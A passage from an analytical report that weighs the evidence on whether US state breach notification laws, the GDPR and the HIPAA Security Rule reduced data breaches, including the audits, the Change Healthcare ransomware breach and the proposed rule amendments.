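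Both methods assume that a law in one state doesn't affect firms in other states, which is doubtful for breach notification. The duty to notify depends on where the customer lives, not where the firm is based. A retailer in Ohio with Californian customers had to notify them from 2003, three years before Ohio had a law. *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Bisogni) describes how organisations with customers in several states have to deal with several laws. If the Ohio retailer improved its security because of California's law, Ohio is a poor example of a state without a law, and the comparison understates the laws' effect.

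### Did identity theft fall?

The first national study was *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). It used identity theft reports filed with the US Federal Trade Commission and found that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1 percent.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, repeated the analysis with FTC data for 2005 to 2010 and found a fall of about 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 percent. When they extended the data to 2019, by which time every state had a law, the estimate shrank to 3 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that the early benefit did not last and point to the growth of online markets for stolen identities in the 2010s.

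The figures don't quite establish that the benefit faded. The interval for the longer period runs from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 2 percent, which includes the 5 percent fall found for the early years. Also, by the 2010s hardly any states without a law were left to serve as a comparison.

Kesari asked the more useful question of what kind of law works. State laws differ considerably, and legislatures keep amending them. Some require a firm to notify a state regulator as well as the victims, some let victims sue, and some let the firm stay silent if it concludes the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. Kesari estimated the effect of each provision on identity theft reports, using synthetic control and FTC data going back to 2000.

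| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| The firm must tell a state regulator | About 10 percent lower |
| The duty to notify covers encrypted data too | About 10 percent lower |
| Basic duty to tell victims, or a right for victims to sue | About 3 to 5 percent lower |
| The firm must report even breaches it considers low-risk | About 5 percent higher |

A 10 percent fall would be worthwhile, since identity theft cost Americans at least $13 billion in 2020. It makes sense that notifying regulators would contribute to it, because a regulator can investigate the firm and recover money for all the victims, while a victim who gets a letter can protect one account. Kesari concludes that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches.

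The 5 percent rise is harder to interpret. People who get a letter about every harmless incident may stop reading them and miss the one that matters. Or the letters may prompt more people to check their accounts and complain to the FTC, which would raise reports without any rise in theft. Breach counts have the same problem, except that they depend on reporting by firms rather than victims. The problem also affects the estimates for the other provisions. If a basic notification law makes victims more likely to file a report, the true fall in identity theft was larger than 3 to 5 percent.

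States that made firms report breaches to the attorney general may also have given that office more staff or passed other consumer laws in the same years. Synthetic control matches states on their past identity theft, but it can't separate the effects of changes made at the same time. Part of the 10 percent effect may therefore come from those other changes rather than from the reporting requirement.

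### Did breaches fall?

A notification law could reduce identity theft without preventing any breaches, because notified victims cancel their cards. To find out whether firms became harder to breach, Vaaler and Greenwood used data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit that has collected reports of breaches since 2005 from state and federal agencies, the press and individuals. They compared the number of breaches and the number of records lost across 765 combinations of state and year from 2005 to 2019.

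They found no significant change in either. The count of breaches was about 4 percent lower in states with a law, well within the range of chance. They repeated the analysis for many subgroups: hacks by outsiders, employees' mistakes, health records, smaller companies, the first few years, laws that let victims sue and laws that require notice to the attorney general. None showed a significant fall. They also found no significant fall under state laws that require firms to secure their data, which are closer to mandated security controls.

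The 95 percent interval around the 4 percent estimate runs from 24 percent fewer breaches to 21 percent more. The study could therefore easily have missed a one-in-five reduction in breaches, which would be a considerable success. The interval is too wide to support the paper's description of these results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data are good enough to show that the effect is about zero.

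The claim of precision depends on a rule of thumb that treats any effect smaller than 36 percent of a standard deviation as negligible. The number of lost records varies so widely across states and years that 36 percent of a standard deviation is 1.74 on the study's logarithmic scale, a factor of about 5.7. By this rule, a law that cut the number of lost records by 82 percent would count as having a negligible effect. For the number of breaches, the threshold is 6.75 a year in each state. The clearinghouse's 9,000 or so incidents average only about 12 per state per year, so a fall of more than half could also count as negligible.

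Vaaler and Greenwood are more careful later in the paper. They estimate that they would need a sample 2.6 to 5.5 times larger to measure the effect on the number of breaches well, and they write that this should "prompt caution in concluding definitively" that the laws don't work. A sample that large can't exist for these years, because there are only fifty states.

Under-reporting adds to the uncertainty because the 4 percent fall is in recorded breaches. If the laws also raised the share of breaches that became public by a tenth, say from 40 to 44 percent, the true fall would be about 13 percent. If they raised it by a quarter, say from 40 to 50 percent, the true fall would be about 23 percent.

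Vaaler and Greenwood acknowledge that breaches became easier for the clearinghouse to find as fourteen states began publishing breach reports during the period. Their regression removes any rise in reporting that affects every state in the same year, but it can't remove a rise in one state caused by that state's own law. They also drop the incidents that came from attorneys general and still find no effect. That is a better test, but the laws can still raise the count, because a firm that has to write to 50,000 customers will often end up in the newspapers, which the clearinghouse also reads.

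Another difficulty is that once most states have a law, difference-in-differences begins to compare states that have just passed one with states that passed theirs years ago. If firms in the older states are still improving, the new law looks less effective than it is. In Vaaler and Greenwood's breakdown of their estimate for stolen records, only about 15 percent of the estimate comes from comparisons with states that did not yet have a law, and those show a fall of 78 percent. The other 85 percent comes from comparisons with states that already had a law, and those show a rise.

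This breakdown looks like a problem, although the paper doesn't treat it as one. The 78 percent figure is too large to believe and must come from few states and years. The paper also uses a newer method that avoids the faulty comparisons, and it showed no clear drop in stolen records. The breakdown is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate of zero, but it isn't evidence of a large effect.

Kim, Wang and Wu (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (*MIS Quarterly*). They also used the staggered dates of the state laws and difference-in-differences, but they tracked individual firms rather than state totals. Firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. The drop was larger at firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, operated where privacy protection was stricter, or held more digital and other intangible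 assets. Both outside attacks and breaches that began inside the firm declined.

Firms under a notification law were also more likely to appoint executives with a background in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their internal controls over it, which may help explain how the laws worked.

### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. A "significant reduction" and a range that extends to 24 percent fewer breaches can both be right if the true reduction is moderate. Vaaler and Greenwood did not detect an effect, but in their abstract they report that there was none.

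The unit of analysis probably explains more of the difference in results. In a state's total, a dental practice losing a laptop and a national chain losing ten million card numbers each count as one breach. If the laws mainly changed companies that hold a lot of sensitive data, as Kim and colleagues report, the change might not show up in that total. Following the same firm over time also removes differences between firms, which a state total can't do. Vaaler and Greenwood separately examined companies outside the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed US companies, and found no effect. They did not test the larger companies alone.

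Vaaler and Greenwood also warn that the state totals may be unreliable because the clearinghouse may assign all the records from a breach to the state where the company is based. For example, when the credit agency Equifax lost the data of 147 million people in 2017, all of their records could have been assigned to its home state, although the victims lived across the country and each state's law applied to its own residents.

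The same fact complicates the study by Kim and colleagues. A national company with customers in California had to notify them of breaches from 2003, whatever its home state required, and by 2009 it had to notify people in most of the country. It is unclear why one more state's law would have made that company noticeably safer, though it may care more about an attorney general and a newspaper close to its headquarters. Even so, any study that sorts large firms state by state into those with and without a duty to notify has a flawed comparison, because firms in the second group often had to notify customers in other states.

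Under-reporting mostly strengthens the finding that breaches fell. If the laws made firms report more, recorded breaches should have risen, so a recorded fall suggests that the true fall was larger. But recorded breaches would also fall if firms reacted to the law by hiding breaches or not looking for them. The evidence on appointments and repaired controls helps address this possibility because it doesn't depend on firms reporting breaches. A firm that had only decided to keep quiet would have had little reason to hire a technical executive.

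Most likely, the laws modestly reduced breaches, mainly at firms with a lot of data to lose, and the state totals are too noisy to show it. This reading gives more weight to Kim and colleagues than to Vaaler and Greenwood. It could change if someone linked the state and firm-level data and found that the firm-level fall came from firms that had stopped reporting breaches.

### What firms had to fear

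The theory depends on firms losing something when they disclose a breach, most obviously customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this with the breach at Home Depot, the American hardware chain. They used difference-in-differences on revenue from 302 of its stores and found no evidence that sales had fallen. Telang also co-wrote the 2011 study that found the fall in identity theft.

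Home Depot is only one retailer, and its customers had little reason to leave because banks usually refund card fraud. Patients or savers might react more strongly. But the theory depends on cases like Home Depot, a well-known company with a very large breach and many competitors. If its customers stayed, a smaller firm with a smaller breach had even less reason to fear losing customers.

Customers also struggle to find out which firms have been careless. Vaaler and Greenwood found that by the middle of 2021 only 19 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, DC) had a public archive of breaches. When Volkswagen's American business lost the details of more than three million customers that year, several of those archives had no entry for it, and Indiana's listed only the date and the number of people affected. Early advocates of the laws had hoped that people would compare firms on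 security, much as they compare prices, but these records contain too little information for that.

Investors react somewhat more than customers. The French data protection regulator, CNIL (2025), summarises studies showing that share prices fall when a company announces a breach. The fall is generally small, but it can be large in the rare cases that the media cover. A 2009 study found that prices recovered quickly.

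The duty to notify customers adds little to the cost of a large breach. A hack of the retailer Target in 2013 affected about 70 million customers, and estimates of the cost range from $248 million to $2.2 billion. A substantial share of that went to banks and card networks, which would have known about the fraud and demanded compensation even without a notification law.

Firms seem to have improved their security a little in response to the laws. CNIL cites two studies as evidence that security investment rose once firms had to disclose breaches. In one of them, Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured how up to date firms kept their web server software, which outsiders can observe. After the laws, the software was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer. The improvement is small, but the measure doesn't depend on breach reports, and old software with known flaws is one of the most common ways for attackers to get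 in. The result is much more consistent with a modest fall in breaches than a large one.

### The exemption for encrypted data

Many states exempt encrypted data from the duty to notify. This is sensible as far as it goes, because if a thief steals a laptop and can't read the disk, nobody is in danger and notifying people would only alarm them.

The exemption also makes encryption more attractive than other security measures, without requiring it. A hospital might be able to afford only one of two measures: encryption, or better checks on what its staff do with patient records. Both reduce the harm from a breach, but with encryption the hospital no longer has to tell anyone when encrypted data go missing. It therefore has a reason to choose encryption even where the checks on staff would protect patients better.

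Encryption works well against a stranger who finds a laptop on a train, but it doesn't stop a clerk who logs in with a valid password and copies records to sell, because the system decrypts the records for anyone with permission to read them. It also fails if the thief takes the key along with the data, or finds the password on a note stuck to the laptop.

In the other study that CNIL cites, the economists Miller and Tucker (2011) found no fall in publicised losses of patient data at American hospitals that used encryption. Losses through insider fraud and missing equipment rose. This is surprising because the exemptions that encouraged hospitals to buy encryption should have cut the number of publicised losses even if nothing else had improved. Staff may have grown careless once they believed the data were safe. Alternatively, the hospitals that bought encryption may have been the ones that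 already had trouble with lost laptops, in which case encryption may have caused none of the increase.

Kesari's estimate points in a similar direction. In states that also required notification when encrypted data was breached, identity theft reports were about 10 percent lower, an effect as large as that of requiring firms to notify a regulator. Ending the exemption for encrypted data may have reduced identity theft because more victims heard about breaches in which the thief could read the data despite the encryption. It may also have led firms to reconsider their security as a whole, instead of only the encryption that had exempted them from notifying victims. The estimate can't distinguish these explanations, and because it measures identity theft, it doesn't show that firms suffered fewer breaches.

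### Evidence from Europe

The GDPR is much stricter than any American breach notification law. A firm must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The regulation also requires appropriate security, and regulators can fine a firm up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

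Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 160,000 Companies Notify Regulators of GDPR Breaches* reports that the law firm DLA Piper counted 443 notifications a day in 2025, up 22 percent after levelling off for several years. The rise could mean more attacks, better detection or more willingness to report, and it isn't possible to tell which from the count alone.

According to GRC Report's *GDPR's Quiet Cybersecurity Payoff*, CNIL estimates that the duty to notify has saved Europe between €585 million and €1.4 billion in cybercrime losses, with about 82 percent of the benefit going to companies. The estimate covers only identity theft, so the full benefit could be larger. However, CNIL enforces the rule it is evaluating, and the wide range shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions.

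A better approach is to measure the stolen data that thieves offer for sale instead of the breaches that firms report. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) does this with a new dataset of breaches and a difference-in-differences design, and estimates that the GDPR reduced stolen data on the illicit market by 60 percent. A firm that hides a breach can't keep its customers' data off a criminal marketplace, so this measure is much less affected by under-reporting. But it misses data that thieves don't offer for sale, and thieves who work for a government are especially unlikely to sell what they steal. Sellers may also have moved to places that researchers don't watch.

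Even if the 60 percent figure is right, notification can account for only part of it. The GDPR introduced the duty to notify together with the security requirement, the fines and limits on how much data a firm may keep. A firm that deletes old customer records has less data to steal, whether or not it must report breaches. The American state laws are a cleaner test of notification by itself, and their effects were far smaller.

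The size of the penalties may explain some of that gap. *Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) found that American companies exposed to the GDPR lost 0.7 to 1.1 percent of their market value when enforcement began. According to the University of East Anglia's account of the study, a breach after that point could lower the share price of a company under the stricter rules by up to 5.3 percent over five days, compared with firms outside them. The paper attributes the drop to investors expecting fines and litigation costs. The sample has only 62 breaches, and 5.3 percent is the top of the range, but the result suggests that investors react more strongly to a breach when a regulator can impose a large fine than when the firm only has to notify its customers. Kesari's results on telling regulators point the same way.

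## Did security rules and self-certification protect patient records?

A federal rule has required American hospitals to secure electronic patient records since 2005. The rule probably prevented some breaches, mainly at hospitals that started with weak security. Hospitals that certified their own compliance also had fewer breaches by outsiders, at least at first. But health organisations reported more than three times as many large breaches in 2023 as in 2010. When federal auditors asked 63 organisations for the risk analysis that the rule requires as a first step, none fully met the requirement.

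### What the Security Rule requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the US Department of Health and Human Services to set national standards for health information. One of them, the HIPAA Security Rule, covers electronic records and applies to healthcare providers, health insurers, and the clearinghouses that pass insurance claims between them. Since 2013 it has also applied directly to their contractors, such as billing firms and cloud hosts. The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces it.

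An organisation has to start with a risk analysis, working out where it keeps patient data, what could go wrong there, and how likely and harmful each problem would be. It then has to reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. A clinic might find, for example, that its nurses take home laptops with thousands of patients' records on them. It could encrypt the laptops, keep the records on a server or stop the nurses taking laptops home, but it couldn't lawfully note the risk and do nothing.

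The rule covers administrative safeguards, such as training staff and deciding who may see which records; physical safeguards, such as locks and the disposal of old disks; and technical safeguards, such as logins, access logs and encryption. It labels many of its specifications either "required" or "addressable". An organisation must carry out a required specification, such as giving every user a separate login. For an addressable one, such as encrypting stored records, it decides whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it decides against the measure, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that would be reasonable.

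"Addressable" therefore doesn't mean optional, but the hospital makes the judgement and records its reasons in a file that perhaps nobody outside will ever read. The rule also leaves the choice of technology to the hospital, as Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* This flexibility lets one rule cover both a village doctor and a chain of a hundred hospitals, but it makes it hard to tell when either has broken the rule.

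### Paying hospitals to certify themselves

In 2009 Congress created payments for hospitals and doctors that adopted electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to make "meaningful use" of its system, which it showed by attestation, a declaration to the government that it had met a list of objectives. One objective was to protect the records, which required the hospital to carry out or review a security risk analysis and correct the weaknesses it found. From 2015 the government also penalised organisations that had not shown meaningful use, according to the software vendor Bluesight.

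The Security Rule already required the same risk analysis, so the security part of the programme paid hospitals to state that they were obeying the law. The statement could still help if it led a senior person to read the analysis, or if signing it falsely was risky.

*EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation* (McNeil, 2016) describes an Ohio lawsuit against Kettering Health System. Kettering had written to a patient, Vicki Sheldon, that several employees, including her ex-husband, had looked at her electronic records without permission. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when somebody claims public money dishonestly. She argued that Kettering had attested that it protected patients' records but had failed to protect hers. She also complained that the hospital did not regularly run the access reports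 its software could produce.

In 2016 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Sheldon's case. The court reasoned that individual breaches didn't make the attestation false, because the programme required a process for analysing and reviewing security. Government guidance said that providers need not "fully mitigate all risks" before attesting. The law didn't require a hospital to run particular reports on a schedule, and Sheldon had not identified a specific false claim for payment.

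The ruling makes sense, since no hospital could honestly promise that its employees would never snoop. But it also means that hospitals were attesting only to a process, so one that had done a superficial risk analysis ran little risk by signing. Outright fraud was riskier, and in 2015 a court sent a hospital's chief financial officer to prison for false attestation and ordered $4.4 million in restitution.

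### Did attesting hospitals have fewer breaches?

Hospitals that chose to attest early were probably better run than those that didn't, so a simple comparison of the two would make the programme look more effective than it was. The most direct test of meaningful use reduces this problem by matching. It estimates how likely each hospital was to attest, based on the hospital's characteristics, and pairs hospitals that attested with similarly likely ones that did not. It then compares the two groups using difference-in-differences.

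The result depended on the kind of breach. Hospitals that attested to meeting Stage 1, the programme's first set of objectives, had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but saw no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by staff, such as stealing records to sell.

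The early fall in outside breaches is the best evidence that self-certification changed something. A hospital that did its first serious risk analysis to qualify for the money might well have found and fixed an unpatched server or an open port. Repeating the statement a year later would have added less, because the obvious problems were already fixed. But matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure, so it can't rule out that hospitals with, for example, an unusually good head of IT both attested early and kept hackers out.

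The rise in accidents probably came from the electronic records themselves. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?* (Kim and Kwon, 2019) found that hospitals that introduced electronic health records had about 3.1 times the risk of a breach, mostly because of accidents. Taking part in a meaningful use initiative, which the paper studied separately from attestation, multiplied the risk of an accidental breach by about 1.8 but had no significant effect on breaches overall. The added risk was greater at larger hospitals, but it did not necessarily rise with the number of components in the records system.

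The programme paid hospitals to examine their security, but it also paid them to put patient records onto systems where one mistaken click could expose thousands of them. A study of the whole programme can only measure the combined effect, so it is a poor guide to what a security attestation would do in a firm whose valuable files were already digital. The finding on malicious insiders is discouraging even for such a firm, because those insiders had valid passwords and the attestation had no measurable effect in stopping them.

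### Does more security technology mean fewer breaches?

A law could require hospitals to install particular security products instead of completing paperwork. Angst and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, from antivirus software and firewalls to encryption and iris scanners. Their data cover about 80 percent of American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with 5,882 hospitals in the final year, and include 938 breaches.

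The researchers expected hospitals with more technologies to have fewer breaches, but those hospitals had more. In 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach, and the gap didn't close over the following years.

Security software is unlikely to have caused many of these breaches. Larger hospitals buy more of it and also have more records, staff and ways to lose data, but the model that relates technology to breaches doesn't adjust for hospital size. A hospital with an intrusion detection system will also notice breaches that a less equipped one would miss. Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals that advertise strong security may attract hackers who want to boast of beating it. They also checked whether hospitals had bought the technology in response to a breach, and found that the timing made little difference to the results.

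Their main explanation is that some hospitals are substantive adopters, which build safeguards into their daily work, while others are symbolic adopters, which have them mainly for show. A symbolic adopter might, for example, install software that nobody learns to use.

No database records which hospitals are symbolic adopters, so the researchers used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over time. The likelihood of a breach rose steeply in one group, which they labelled symbolic, and stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the other, which they labelled substantive. Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, religious and slower to adopt other technology, and to belong to smaller chains. Teaching hospitals tended to be in the substantive group, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

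The model put hospitals in the symbolic group because their breaches rose, so the study can't show that symbolic security led to breaches. It does show that breaches rose much faster at some hospitals than at others, and that the hospitals with the faster rise have several features one would expect of an organisation that treats security as a formality.

The symbolic group also seems to be small. By 2013, its hospitals were about 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach than the rest, according to the model. Only 121 hospitals in the data had a breach that year, so the group can't have held many more than 320 hospitals (121 / 0.38), about one in twenty. The researchers counted a breach at a chain against every hospital in the chain, so a few mid-sized for-profit chains with repeated breaches could have produced much of the pattern.

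The study's coefficients also do not support the claim that security technology worked for the substantive adopters. In that group, each additional technology was associated with higher odds of a breach in every year. By 2013 the odds were about 70 percent higher, compared with about 40 percent in the symbolic group. The estimates for the symbolic group are imprecise, but they do not suggest that substantive adopters got more protection from each technology.

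The number of security products a hospital owns is a poor indicator of how safe its records are. The researchers didn't expect this finding, but it is the one that holds up. A rule requiring hospitals to own all ten technologies would have been easy to check but might have achieved very little.

### Where compliance helped

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, provides better evidence that the organisation matters. Compliance can reduce breaches, but a breach can also reduce compliance, or at least reveal that it was poor. Kwon and Johnson estimated both effects together to avoid mistaking one for the other, and did so separately for hospitals with mature and immature security operations.

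Compliance significantly improved actual security in the immature hospitals but made no difference in the mature ones, where breaches lowered compliance. Kwon and Johnson infer that mature hospitals act mainly out of concern for security, while immature ones act mainly to comply. A simple reading is that the Security Rule works as a minimum standard, which improves security at a hospital with no proper access logs but requires nothing new of one that already monitors its network around the clock.

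This study measures compliance by the hospitals' own perception. A badly run hospital may not know that it is breaking the rule, and the federal audits suggest that many health organisations were unaware of their own violations. Such errors would normally make a real effect harder to detect, so it is a little reassuring that the study found an effect in the immature hospitals.

### What happened when the rule reached contractors

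Before 2013, the Security Rule applied to hospitals and insurers but not directly to their contractors. The Omnibus Rule made contractors directly liable from September 23, 2013. This gave researchers a natural experiment, because hospitals had already been under the same mandate for years.

*Profiles in patient privacy protection* (Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) compares contractors with healthcare providers, using the 1,819 breaches of more than 500 people's records reported between October 2009 and January 2017. Contractors' breaches fell from 3.57 a month before the deadline to 2.84 after it, while healthcare providers' breaches rose from 13.27 to 22.57. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore a fall of 10.03 a month in contractors' breaches relative to providers' (−0.73 − 9.30). A second method, which projects the earlier trends forward, estimates that 165 breaches were prevented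 in total. The journal version (Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), with data up to August 2017, estimates 180 prevented breaches, which could have affected nearly 18 million people.

Most of the estimated reduction of 10.03 breaches a month comes from the rise at providers. The calculation assumes that without the new rule contractors would also have had 9.3 more breaches a month, bringing them to 3.6 times their earlier rate. Providers' breaches rose by only 70 percent. If contractors' breaches had risen by the same percentage, they would have reached about 6.1 a month, and the rule would have prevented about 3.2 a month, or roughly 130 over the 40 months. That is still more than half of the breaches contractors would otherwise have had.

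A more serious problem is that Yaraghi and Gopal's total of 279 seems to include only breaches that contractors reported themselves. When a contractor loses a hospital's data, the hospital may file the report instead. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) used the same federal database but also counted breaches that a hospital or insurer reported and marked as involving a contractor. Its yearly figures for 2009 to 2016 add up to 395.

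On this wider count, contractor breaches rose by 31 percent, from an average of about 50 a year from 2010 to 2013 to about 65 a year from 2014 to 2016. Breaches that didn't involve a contractor rose by 38 percent. The rule may have slowed the growth slightly, but much of the fall that Yaraghi and Gopal found could reflect a change in who filled in the form. Contractors' share of breaches stayed at about 21 or 22 percent until 2019, then jumped to 37 percent from 2020 to 2025, as hospitals moved more of their data to outside companies.

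Stricter state laws don't seem to have helped much either. *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu, 2024) compared states whose health privacy laws go beyond HIPAA with states that rely on HIPAA alone, before and after 2013, and found no significant difference in the number of people affected. That measure is noisy. In Ignatovski's data, the median breach affected 3,790 people and the mean was 96,461, because a few enormous breaches dominate the total. One enormous breach in a strict state could hide a real improvement at every other hospital there.

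### Who checks

A 2009 law requires the Office for Civil Rights to audit health organisations periodically. The office began with a pilot of 115 on-site audits. In the second round, in 2016 and 2017, it remotely audited 166 providers, insurers and clearinghouses and 41 contractors. Each organisation had ten business days to upload its documents, which auditors rated from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt to comply).

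The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) gives the ratings for each duty. The table shows how many of the 166 organisations met each duty fully or substantially (a rating of 1 or 2), leaving out those to which it didn't apply. A random draw decided whether each organisation was asked about privacy and notification or about security.

| Duty | Organisations rated | Rated 1 or 2 |
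|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice on the website | 100 | 75 |
| Notify people of a breach on time | 96 | 73 |
| Put the right content in the privacy notice | 103 | 36 |
| Put the right content in the breach letter | 98 | 29 |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11 |
| Carry out a risk analysis | 63 | 9 |
| Manage the risks it finds | 63 | 4 |

Organisations did well on the two duties that each require one simple act visible to outsiders, and worst on those that require continuing work. Of the 63 organisations, 13 showed no evidence of a serious attempt at a risk analysis, more than a decade after the rule took effect. Another 21 made what the auditors called negligible efforts. A typical reason for that rating was that the organisation had submitted policies copied from a trade association's template.

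The 166 organisations included only 25 hospitals and 5 health systems, along with 83 practitioners and 27 pharmacies. Of the 166, 63 were selected for the security questions, so perhaps ten hospitals in the whole country had to show an auditor their risk analysis. That is too few to estimate how many hospitals had attested to a risk analysis they had barely done. With so few audits, an organisation that hadn't done a risk analysis was very unlikely to face an auditor.

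The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, reviewed the HIPAA audits in its report *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). The auditors had checked only 8 of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules. Only two of the eight came from the Security Rule, both on administrative safeguards, and none covered physical or technical safeguards. An organisation could therefore have passed with unlocked servers and unencrypted records. The inspector general concluded that the audit programme had not been effective at improving security.

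Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog finds gaps in HHS health data privacy audits* (2024) adds that the audit office had no process for following up on its findings and had conducted no audits since 2017. The office agreed with most of the recommendations but blamed its small budget and Congress's failure to increase it. Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume* (2024) reports that the office told the inspector general it expected to resume audits around the end of 2024.

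Besides auditing, the office investigates complaints and breaches, and it can impose fines or require a plan of corrections. But a breach investigation starts only after an organisation has lost data. For organisations that haven't had a breach, the rule has depended almost entirely on self-assessment. The studies of hospitals are therefore limited evidence about mandates in general, because they mostly measure the effects of a rule that the government seldom checked. A rule with frequent, thorough audits might have worked better.

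### What happened to breaches overall

*Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) counted breaches of at least 500 patients' records. Organisations reported 216 in 2010 and 745 in 2023. Hacking and other IT incidents accounted for 4 percent of the breaches in 2010 and 81 percent in 2024. Ransomware, which locks up an organisation's files until it pays, was involved in no breaches in 2010, 222 in 2021 and 61 in the first ten months of 2024. But those 61 breaches accounted for 69 percent of the records affected in that period.

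This rise doesn't prove that the Security Rule failed, because nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without it. Over the same years, hospitals moved their records from paper to computer networks, and criminals found that a hospital locked out of its records is under great pressure to pay a ransom. The rule would have had to become much more effective just to keep breaches level.

In Ignatovski's data, breaches caused by theft, typically of laptops and other equipment, fell from 135 in 2010 to 10 in 2024. Encryption and the move from laptops to central servers probably explain some of the fall. But part of it may only reflect which thefts are counted. Federal law, like many state laws, exempts encrypted data from the duty to notify, so the theft of a properly encrypted laptop doesn't appear in the figures.

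### The Change Healthcare breach

The largest health data breach in American history happened at a company subject to the Security Rule. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 a ransomware attack stopped much of that traffic, so providers across the country had trouble getting paid and some patients had trouble filling prescriptions. Jiang and colleagues cite an early count of 100 million people affected and response costs of $2.4 billion. By the summer of 2025, the company had raised its count to about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population.

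UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, Andrew Witty, explained the break-in to Congress in May 2024. On February 12, criminals used a stolen username and password to log in to a portal that let staff reach their computers remotely. The portal didn't require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. The intruders moved from there into other systems, copied data and, nine days later, set off the ransomware. Witty said company policy required a second factor on every system that could be reached from outside, but that the portal didn't have one.

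The Security Rule required Change to verify that anyone seeking access to patient records was who they claimed to be. It didn't mention a second factor, so a company could argue that a password was enough. The better argument against Change is based on the rule's requirement to analyze and reduce risks. Criminals often steal passwords, so an accurate analysis would have identified a remote portal with only a password as a serious risk, which the company would then have had to reduce. But a regulator would have had to make that argument after the fact, from a general duty. An explicit requirement for a second factor would have made the argument unnecessary.

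An explicit requirement for a second login factor might still not have prevented the breach. Change's owner already required one in its own policy, but somebody had missed a server or not got round to it. The company lacked a reliable way to find the exception. An outside tester trying every remote login would probably have found it within days. RAND lists a second login factor at SL1, the lowest of its security levels for model weights.

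Ignatovski's data show 638 million people affected by breaches from 2009 to 2025, counting a person once for each breach, and 45 percent of them were in breaches that involved a contractor. These figures probably leave out the Change breach, because Jiang and colleagues reach 733 million with data that end a year earlier. Adding Change's 192.7 million people and treating it as a contractor raises the contractors' share to about 58 percent.

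### The stricter rule that has stalled

In January 2025 the health department proposed the first changes to the Security Rule since 2013. The reason it gave was the sharp increase in large breaches between 2018 and 2023, according to Bourque (2026), in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*. The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable specifications and make all of them mandatory. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list its other main demands:

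- encryption and a second login factor, with new and expanded requirements for both
- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
- a vulnerability scan at least every six months and a penetration test at least once a year
- a compliance audit and an updated risk analysis at least once a year
- written verification, at least once a year, that contractors have certain technical safeguards in place

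Several of the proposed requirements address what went wrong at Change. The inventory should have listed the portal, and the annual test should have found that it accepted a password alone. The audit is a weaker measure because organisations would audit their own compliance, and the federal audits showed how much an organisation can overlook in its own paperwork.

Health organisations objected to the cost, which the department estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. A small rural hospital would have to pay for the changes from the same budget as its nurses. Others objected to the wording. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations"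 without naming any standard or source. One respected body may advise changing passwords regularly while another advises against it, and a hospital would have to guess which one an investigator would apply. The vague wording has an advantage, because a rule that names today's encryption method could oblige hospitals to keep using it after it has been broken. The department could avoid both problems by publishing a list of accepted standards and updating it each year.

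The proposal has not become law. The government had planned to finish it in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the proposal's official status has changed from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", although the new date suggests that the department still intends to finalise at least part of it.

Past HIPAA rules have been slow as well. The department proposed extending HIPAA to contractors in July 2010 and finished that rule in January 2013. Both steps happened under one president, whereas the new proposal has already passed from one administration to the next (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). In November 2026 the department finished changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule, 5 years and 11 months after proposing them (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). If the stricter Security Rule took as long, it would be finished in December 2030.

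## Did annual certification and card-industry audits protect financial data?

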